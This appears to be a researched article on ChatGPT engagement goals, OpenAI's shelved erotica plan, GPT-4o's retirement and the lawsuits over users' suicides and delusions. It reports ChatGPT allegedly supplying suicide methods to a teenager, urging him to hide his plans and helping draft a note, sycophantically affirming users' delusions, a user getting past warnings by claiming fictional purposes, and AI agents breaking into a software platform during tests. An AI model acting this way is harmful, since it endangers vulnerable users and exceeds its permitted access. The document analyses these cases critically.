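- Every existing user opens it slightly more often, on 2.1 days a week.
- About 27 million people who used it on four days a week begin to use it on all seven.

The daily total would be the same in all three cases. The first would be ordinary growth, while the third could be a sign of either a very useful product or a habit that worries users' families.

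OpenAI couldn't have reached the goal through people in crisis alone. Even if all 1.2 million users with signs of heightened emotional attachment used ChatGPT every day, they would make up only about 0.5% of daily users in this example, so we needn't assume that anyone wanted dependent users. But a change that makes ChatGPT slightly more appealing to everyone could seriously harm a small group without much effect on the total number of daily users.

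### How to tell usefulness from dependence

To tell the two apart, OpenAI would have to measure what happens in users' lives as well as whether they return. It could randomly give some users a less validating version of ChatGPT for a couple of months and leave others with the usual one. This would avoid the main ethical problem with an experiment on delusions, because the changed version would be the safer one. It would also avoid the main weakness of the 2025 study with MIT, in which people chose how much to use the chatbot.

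Usefulness and dependence predict different results for the group with the more validating version:

| Measure | If validation makes ChatGPT more useful | If it makes people more dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Return rate | Higher | Higher |
| Problems solved, checked weeks later | More | No more |
| Sleep, work and time with other people | The same or better | Worse |
| Use beyond what the person had intended | The same | More |

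The return rate is the only one of the four measures that can't distinguish them. The second measure needs outside evidence where possible, such as whether the job application went out or the code runs, because Brooks would have reported enormous progress in his second week. The last measure compares how much people say at the start they want to use ChatGPT with how much they then use it. Someone who planned on half an hour a day and regularly spends five hours has a problem that a satisfaction survey might miss.

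OpenAI would also have to look at the heaviest users separately. A few thousand people would probably be enough to detect changes in sleep or social life, though not in rare psychiatric crises.

In its August post, OpenAI promised to improve how it measures real-world usefulness over the long term, but it didn't describe a measure or set a date. A year later, Lauren Haber Jonas, who leads OpenAI's work on young people, said the company saw no current problem of excessive use but had taken a conservative approach because research was lacking, according to The Insider's *OpenAI запускает отдельную версию ChatGPT для подростков*. The caution was right, but the lack of research also gave the company little basis for concluding that there was no problem.

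### Who opposed the plan for adult content?

Altman argued that OpenAI should allow erotica because it should "treat adult users like adults". When people objected, he replied that the company was not "the elected moral police of the world". Staff who defended Replika in 2020 had argued much the same. Altman also suggested that erotic content would boost growth and revenue, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had probably seen "a strong demand signal from users" and had no good option.

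He announced the plan without warning his staff, hours after OpenAI had introduced a council of eight outside experts on wellbeing and AI. OpenAI intended to ask the council how erotica might affect users, though it would have been more useful to ask before announcing the plan.

The council unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026. Its members warned that erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it would go ahead.

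Moore and colleagues found that conversations ran longer after romantic messages, which gives some support to the worry about dependence, though we can't tell from their logs how erotica would affect an ordinary adult. The worry about minors was more concrete, because OpenAI's software was still misclassifying many of them as adults.

OpenAI's employees raised other objections, including compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real relationships. Engineers had built the models to avoid sexual content, and when they trained the models on such content, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

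OpenAI delayed the launch of the adult content option from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, and later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. OpenAI said it first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September the plan still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

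The council's objections do not seem to have been what stopped the feature, since OpenAI kept working on it for about two months after hearing them. Some investors had meanwhile asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suggests that this may have been decisive. By March, the investors' complaint, the filtering trouble and the age errors were all reasons not to go ahead. OpenAI might have kept a more profitable product despite the same advice from the council.

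### Two departures

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president for product policy, had criticized the plan inside the company. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, reportedly telling her it was for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. The timing is a reason for suspicion, but not proof of why OpenAI fired her.

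Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how its models should respond to users in distress, also left. Her departure became public in November 2025, and she joined Anthropic the following January. OpenAI lost her soon after it published its first figures on the crises, when experience with the new taxonomies was especially valuable. Researchers often move between AI companies, so her departure isn't evidence of a quarrel over usage.

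### The end of GPT-4o

Questions about GPT-4o dominated a public Q&A in October 2025. Altman said that some users really loved the model and that it "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He promised to keep it available to paying adults. In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

OpenAI's official reason for moving people off GPT-4o was falling use. But the Wall Street Journal reported, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer ones. Both reasons may be true, and falling use would have made the safety decision much easier.

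OpenAI said only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption is probably too low, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries refer to hundreds of millions of daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its 800 million weekly users, the number would be 800,000.

The percentage also understates how popular the model was among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restricted it to subscribers. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

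More than 20,000 people signed petitions against GPT-4o's retirement, which was set for the day before Valentine's Day. Many who had romantic relationships with their chatbots took the date as a cruel joke. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, said that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt the previous April, and he called the decision "evil". His account is compatible with those of people the model harmed, since a chatbot's warmth might save one person and encourage another's delusion, but nobody has counted both groups.

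Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users could grieve as they would for a friend, because they were losing a support system they relied on. Other users tried to train their own copy of GPT-4o on the original's answers, which they could still get through OpenAI's API. A copy might keep the personality, but it would lack safety routing and reviewers who could alert a relative.

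OpenAI was right to retire the model, given how much better its successors did in tests of delusional conversations, but it handled the timing badly. After Altman's promise in October, subscribers got about two weeks' notice, which is very short for people the company itself considered unusually attached. Announcing a retirement date in August 2025, several months ahead, would have given them time to adjust and might have prevented the second round of protests.

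### Usage after the alerts

It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI met Turley's 5% goal. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, which reviews the company's growth from 2023 to 2025, reported that daily and weekly users were still reaching all-time highs but gave no figure for daily users. The title of The Decoder's February 2026 article, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*, suggests that growth had faltered in between.

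OpenAI had also hoped to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. In *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*, Palazzolo and Woo report, from internal information they obtained, that it was only just approaching that number in July 2026. Missing the target gave the company a reason to keep pushing for growth long after the code red.

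## What do the lawsuits allege about OpenAI's decisions, and how does OpenAI answer?

Several families allege in lawsuits that OpenAI's pursuit of growth led to their relatives' deaths. Matthew and Maria Raine were the first to sue the company over a death. Their son Adam died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16, after seven months of conversations with ChatGPT.

### Adam Raine and the August 2025 complaint

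Adam lived in southern California with his parents and three siblings. His family and friends knew him as a prankster. He played basketball for his school and wanted to become a psychiatrist. Then he lost his place on the team, his bowel illness got worse, and he switched to online classes. He started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and by November he was telling it about his suicidal thoughts.

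Adam Raine never told his parents that he was suicidal. They found the conversations on his phone after he died, and their complaint quotes many of them. They allege that ChatGPT at first encouraged Adam to think positively, but from January 2025 gave him information about suicide methods. He survived more than one attempt in March. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of what he was planning and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden. It also repeatedly advised him to seek help, and told him to get medical attention after two of the incidents. His parents allege that it helped him draft a suicide note in his last week.

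The family sued OpenAI, Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Law reported that the suit includes claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Edelson PC (2026), one of the firms representing the family, also lists failure to warn and deceptive business practices.

The Raines blame OpenAI's decision to release GPT-4o in May 2024, a year before Adam died. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market" to win the AI race. He expects to prove that the release raised the company's value by hundreds of billions of dollars. Tech Justice Law, which also represents the family, said in a press release that the lawyers expect to submit evidence that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release and that Ilya Sutskever quit over it.

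Sutskever did announce his departure the day after the release, but he wrote in his public farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI under its current leaders. This doesn't disprove the claim, because people who leave a company often have reasons to be polite. His testimony would be much better evidence than either the farewell or the press release.

OpenAI released HH two weeks after Adam died, so the April 2025 dispute over that version can't explain his death. A jury might still hear about the dispute as evidence of how the company made decisions. Adam probably used GG in his last weeks, and much less is publicly known about how OpenAI approved that version.

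### Did OpenAI loosen its rules on suicide?

The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules on suicide conversations, in May 2024 and again in February 2025, to keep people talking. Their original complaint was closer to alleging recklessness. Intentional misconduct is harder to prove, but it can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation for the family.

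OpenAI has published its rules from several dates, so anyone can check part of this claim.

| Date | Document | Rule on suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Guidelines for people who reviewed the model's answers | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | First Model Spec | Don't encourage or enable self-harm. Offer support and crisis resources. Don't tell users that they can't talk about it |
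| February 2025 | Revised Model Spec | Don't encourage or enable self-harm. Respond with care and direct the user to help. The rule is in a section on risky situations |

The Raines are right that OpenAI moved from refusal towards conversation, but the 2022 and 2024 rules are only partly comparable. The 2022 rule covers requests for harmful content, while the 2024 rule also covers someone who confides in the chatbot. The Raines also object that in February 2025, OpenAI stopped treating suicide as disallowed content and merely told the model to take care. The February text does treat suicide as a risky situation, but it keeps the ban on enabling self-harm. If ChatGPT gave Adam the information his parents describe, it broke both versions of OpenAI's written rules.

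OpenAI also had a good reason for the change, because a person who admits to suicidal thoughts and gets a flat refusal may not try again with anyone else. But staying in such a conversation is safe only if the chatbot keeps behaving well, and OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken over long exchanges. The company had told its model to keep talking in the situations where its safeguards were least reliable. The Raines would have a good argument for negligence on that basis, without needing to prove that anyone had wanted a weaker rule.

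They also criticize an instruction to "assume best intentions", which they say overrode the referral to crisis help. The instruction is sensible for most questions but risky when a user who has talked about killing himself says he is now asking for a story.

According to the amended complaint, Adam's use of ChatGPT rose from a few dozen exchanges a day in January to about 300 a day in April, after the February revision. The timing fits the family's theory, but Adam was also becoming more unwell, and OpenAI replaced the model in late March. A new Model Spec doesn't change a model until OpenAI trains that model differently, and the public versions of the Spec don't show whether or when that happened. OpenAI's training records would show this, and its employees' messages might explain why they rewrote the rule.

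### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called Adam's death devastating but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company says Adam told ChatGPT that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used the chatbot. It says he had also obtained detailed information about suicide from at least one other AI platform and a website devoted to the subject. According to OpenAI, he wrote that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and been ignored.

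OpenAI argues that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he got around its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was building a character. The company's terms of use prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safeguards, and they require parental consent for users under 18. OpenAI therefore considers Adam's use of ChatGPT misuse.

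Adam's history is the most serious part of this defence. If the transcripts support OpenAI's account, ChatGPT didn't start his suicidal thinking, though it may still have made it worse. His parents may dispute some of the history because OpenAI's account relies on what he wrote to ChatGPT while he was in crisis.

The terms of use are a weaker defence. The Model Spec instructed ChatGPT to keep talking with suicidal users, so OpenAI clearly expected such conversations, and hardly anyone reads a contract in a crisis. The referrals help OpenAI, but they also help the Raines, because if ChatGPT responded to signs of danger more than 100 times, it is harder to argue that a story about a fictional character kept it from detecting the danger.

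OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published on 25 November, promised to handle such cases with "care, transparency, and respect". The company wrote that the Raines had quoted selective parts of the chats and that the court needed the full picture, including "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". OpenAI had limited the sensitive evidence it cited in public and had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only a portion of the transcripts sealed, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

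In the same update, OpenAI promised to seek only information relevant to the case. A few months earlier, it had asked the family for footage of Adam's memorial services, a list of the people who attended, and the names of everyone who had supervised him in the past five years. Edelson called the requests "despicable". The request for supervisors' names has an obvious purpose, since teachers and coaches might know how Adam was doing before he used ChatGPT, but OpenAI's reason for requesting the footage is much less clear.

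### The seven suits of November 2025

Seven more people or families sued OpenAI in California on 6 November 2025. Four of the suits concern the suicides of Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joe Ceccanti (48). In the other three, Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks allege that ChatGPT drew them into delusions.

The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project brought all seven. They set out the shared theory in a motion published with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). According to the lawyers, OpenAI released an unreasonably dangerous product without reasonable safety tests, and didn't warn users of the risks. They allege that five features encouraged psychological dependence:

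- a memory that stored intimate details
- human-like mannerisms that suggested empathy
- sycophancy that mirrored and affirmed users' emotions
- replies that pushed people to continue the conversation
- availability at any hour, which could displace human relationships

The complaint about sycophancy has the most evidence, since OpenAI has admitted that it released an overly flattering model and had no test for sycophancy. The complaint about constant availability is weaker, because crisis lines are also open all night and nobody considers that a defect. The lawyers may do better by arguing about the features in combination, because a chatbot that flatters people does more harm if it also remembers them and is always available.

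Parts of the motion go further than the evidence. The lawyers write that ChatGPT "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", but researchers have much better evidence that chatbots worsen existing delusions than that they start new ones. The lawyers also refer to a "complete lack" of safeguards, but ChatGPT had safeguards. The better complaint is that they failed in the conversations where people needed them most.

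The four suits over suicides also cite a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Shamblin's parents cite the manslaughter law as well. The suits are civil, so nobody faces prison. The families rely on negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a law that protects people can count as proof of carelessness. Proving that the aid or encouragement was deliberate will be difficult, because a chatbot has no intentions in law and the families would have to show what people at OpenAI knew and chose to do.

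### Users with a known illness

Michael Lines sued in July 2026. His suit appears to be the one described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In that suit, a California man with bipolar disorder who shared intense delusions with ChatGPT alleges that the chatbot, because it lacked safeguards, drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

If the user was already ill, OpenAI can more easily argue that the illness caused the harm. But a defendant usually can't escape responsibility merely because the person it injured was unusually fragile, and OpenAI could hardly claim that it didn't expect some of its hundreds of millions of users to have bipolar disorder. The case against OpenAI would be stronger still if the user had told ChatGPT about his diagnosis, because the warning would then have been in the conversation.

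Suits like this also fit the medical evidence better than suits by people who say they were healthy before they used ChatGPT.

### Is ChatGPT a product?

Whether ChatGPT is a product matters because of a rule called strict liability, which applies to products and generally not to services. If a ladder collapses because of a defect, the injured person can win without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Someone who sues an accountant over bad advice has to prove carelessness.

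OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the San Francisco cases, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). It made the same argument in October 2026 against three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026). The argument has some basis, since ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, changes without notice and writes something different for each person. But OpenAI also designs one model, tests it and distributes it to everyone, much as a manufacturer does.

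An earlier suit against another chatbot company, Character.AI, provides only limited guidance. National Law Review's article says that the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that the question was unresolved and that the parties settled before the court reached the merits. These accounts can both be right, because the judge ruled at an early stage, when courts assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and only let the claims continue. The ruling also came from a federal court in Florida, so judges in San Francisco don't have to follow it.

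National Law Review's article also predicts that a ruling accepting the "service" argument would decide the cases. That is probably too strong, since the families also claim negligence, which can apply to services. They would lose the easier claim but could still argue that OpenAI was careless.

### What would count as a defective design?

Under the first of California's two tests for defective design, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines make this argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). It suits their case because jurors need no technical training to decide whether a homework helper should urge a suicidal boy to hide his plans from his family.

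Under the second test, the jury weighs a design's benefits against its risks. Once a family shows that the design caused the harm, OpenAI must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. It could point to the many people who found ChatGPT useful or comforting, including the man who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide. The families would try to show that OpenAI could have built a safer product that kept most of these benefits.

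The families could cite OpenAI's later changes as examples of a safer design, but a court's decision to admit that evidence may depend on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. California doesn't allow plaintiffs to use later repairs to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise avoid making them. The state's supreme court ruled in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this restriction doesn't apply to strict liability. If ChatGPT is a product, the families could probably present the October 2025 retraining as evidence that a safer design was possible. OpenAI would have a better chance of keeping that evidence out if ChatGPT is a service.

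OpenAI may also argue that the families are suing over ChatGPT's words. Section 230, a federal law, protects online services from liability for what other people post, and the First Amendment protects speech. In June 2026, a California judge rejected both defenses in a case that a jury had decided against Meta and YouTube. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that she distinguished between harmful content and harmful design. Meta expects to win on appeal.

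The ruling helps the families less than it might seem to. A person can object to Instagram's endless scrolling without objecting to any particular post, but ChatGPT's flattery exists only in the words it writes. Section 230 is still a poor defense for OpenAI, because its own model writes those words, though its free speech argument may be harder to dismiss than Instagram's was.

### Causation when someone has died by suicide

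Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the link between an earlier wrong and the death. They make exceptions, for example when the defendant had a special duty to protect the person or caused a mental state in which the person couldn't control a suicidal impulse. OpenAI describes Adam's earlier illness, his other sources of information and the people he said ignored him to argue that ChatGPT didn't cause his death.

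In California, the families generally have to prove that OpenAI's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, not that ChatGPT was the only cause. A death can have several such factors, and a jury can divide responsibility among the people or companies it finds at fault. So OpenAI could still lose even if it is right that Adam was suicidal before he used ChatGPT.

Proving that a chatbot was a substantial factor will be difficult. Expert witnesses can't know how Adam's last months would have gone without ChatGPT, and population studies can't show what happened to one boy. The transcripts are better evidence because a jury can read what he intended before a reply and what he did after it, but it will still have to guess what he would otherwise have done.

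People who survived may face an extra obstacle. The first Mondaq article describes how a federal court threw out addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because New York law required a physical injury. That decision doesn't bind California courts, but Brooks and others whose injuries were mainly psychological can expect OpenAI to raise the point.

### What the states allege

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 for product liability and failure to warn. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. These eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so the complaints do not reflect eight independent investigations.

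The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, and that it misled parents in particular. The harms they list are encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions, dangerous medical advice, and poor tax advice. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app, and its unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research, as evidence that it made its products appear safer than they were.

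The states have an easier task than the families in one respect. Under consumer-protection law, a state usually has to show that a company misled consumers about something important, but it doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. OpenAI can defend a vague phrase such as "trustworthy and reliable" as ordinary sales talk, but an age rating or a promise of resources is specific enough to check.

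OpenAI's public admissions could help either side. A state can quote the August 2025 post admitting a weakness in long conversations to show that earlier assurances were wrong, while OpenAI can cite it to show that it told the public about the problem.

The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, and laws of this kind commonly allow financial penalties too. OpenAI's general position, stated in November 2025, is that it has safeguards for people in sensitive conversations, "especially teens", and keeps improving them. The institute that tested ChatGPT for Teens found serious faults in those safeguards a week before the eight states sued, but OpenAI disputed its methods.

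California's attorney general also sued OpenAI in November 2026. Unlike the suits over harm to young ChatGPT users, that case is about AI agents that broke into a software platform during tests (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

### Where the San Francisco cases stand

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 of the private suits together in San Francisco. The cases remain separate, but one judge manages the legal questions and evidence they share. OpenAI supported grouping the cases. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son. The Raines had sued ten weeks before the November plaintiffs and probably feared having to wait for them. Murphy then paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over.

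Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases. By early August, about a year after the Raines sued, he had approved four co-lead counsel and a six-member steering committee to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned that he would change the team if its members didn't cooperate.

The group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The family alleges that when Mathias wrote about suicide in late March, ChatGPT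 neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so if the dates are right, the family can't blame that model for the last conversations. The case could test OpenAI's newer safeguards, which the Raines' case can't. The complaint about emergency services is also partly about policy, because OpenAI had openly decided not to call the police about users who were a danger only to themselves.

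Judges outside the coordinated group have made a few rulings, but none on whether OpenAI is liable. First County Bank's case concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the estate's suit because it overlapped with the bank's. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 and accused the company of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law", according to Courthouse News.

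Seeborg explained that ChatGPT might have encouraged Soelberg's delusions in a way that caused his mother's death but not his own, or the reverse. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes this explanation. Seeborg decided only that both cases could go ahead.

In the Jane Doe case, a judge ordered OpenAI in April to keep her former boyfriend's account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports OpenAI's statement that it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. That timing is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reply to Doe's warning the previous November.

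OpenAI is also resisting a duty to warn people about dangerous users. In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, it argued that it shouldn't have to meet the standard that applies to psychotherapists (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge threats. But OpenAI employs reviewers who already decide whether some conversations are dangerous enough to report, so it can't claim that it never makes such judgements.

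None of the rulings reported up to 1 December 2026 decides whether OpenAI is responsible for a user's death or delusions. Public reports give no trial date for the coordinated cases and describe no internal OpenAI documents or sworn testimony released through them. The main allegations are therefore still untested:

| Untested allegation | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI released GPT-4o over its safety team's objections | Test schedules, staff messages and Sutskever's testimony |
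| It weakened its suicide rules to keep users talking | Drafts of the Model Spec, training records and the authors' reasons |
| GPT-4o's design was defective | Internal tests of GPT-4o and of safer versions that OpenAI could have released |
| ChatGPT was a substantial factor in a death or delusion | Full transcripts, medical records and expert testimony |
| OpenAI misled parents and other consumers about safety | Its public claims, compared with what its staff knew at the time |

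OpenAI holds most of this evidence, and the plaintiffs can demand it through discovery, the exchange of documents and testimony before a trial. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in California's case over AI agents could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Discovery could do the same in these lawsuits, but the public may see little of the evidence if OpenAI settles before trial, as Character.AI did.
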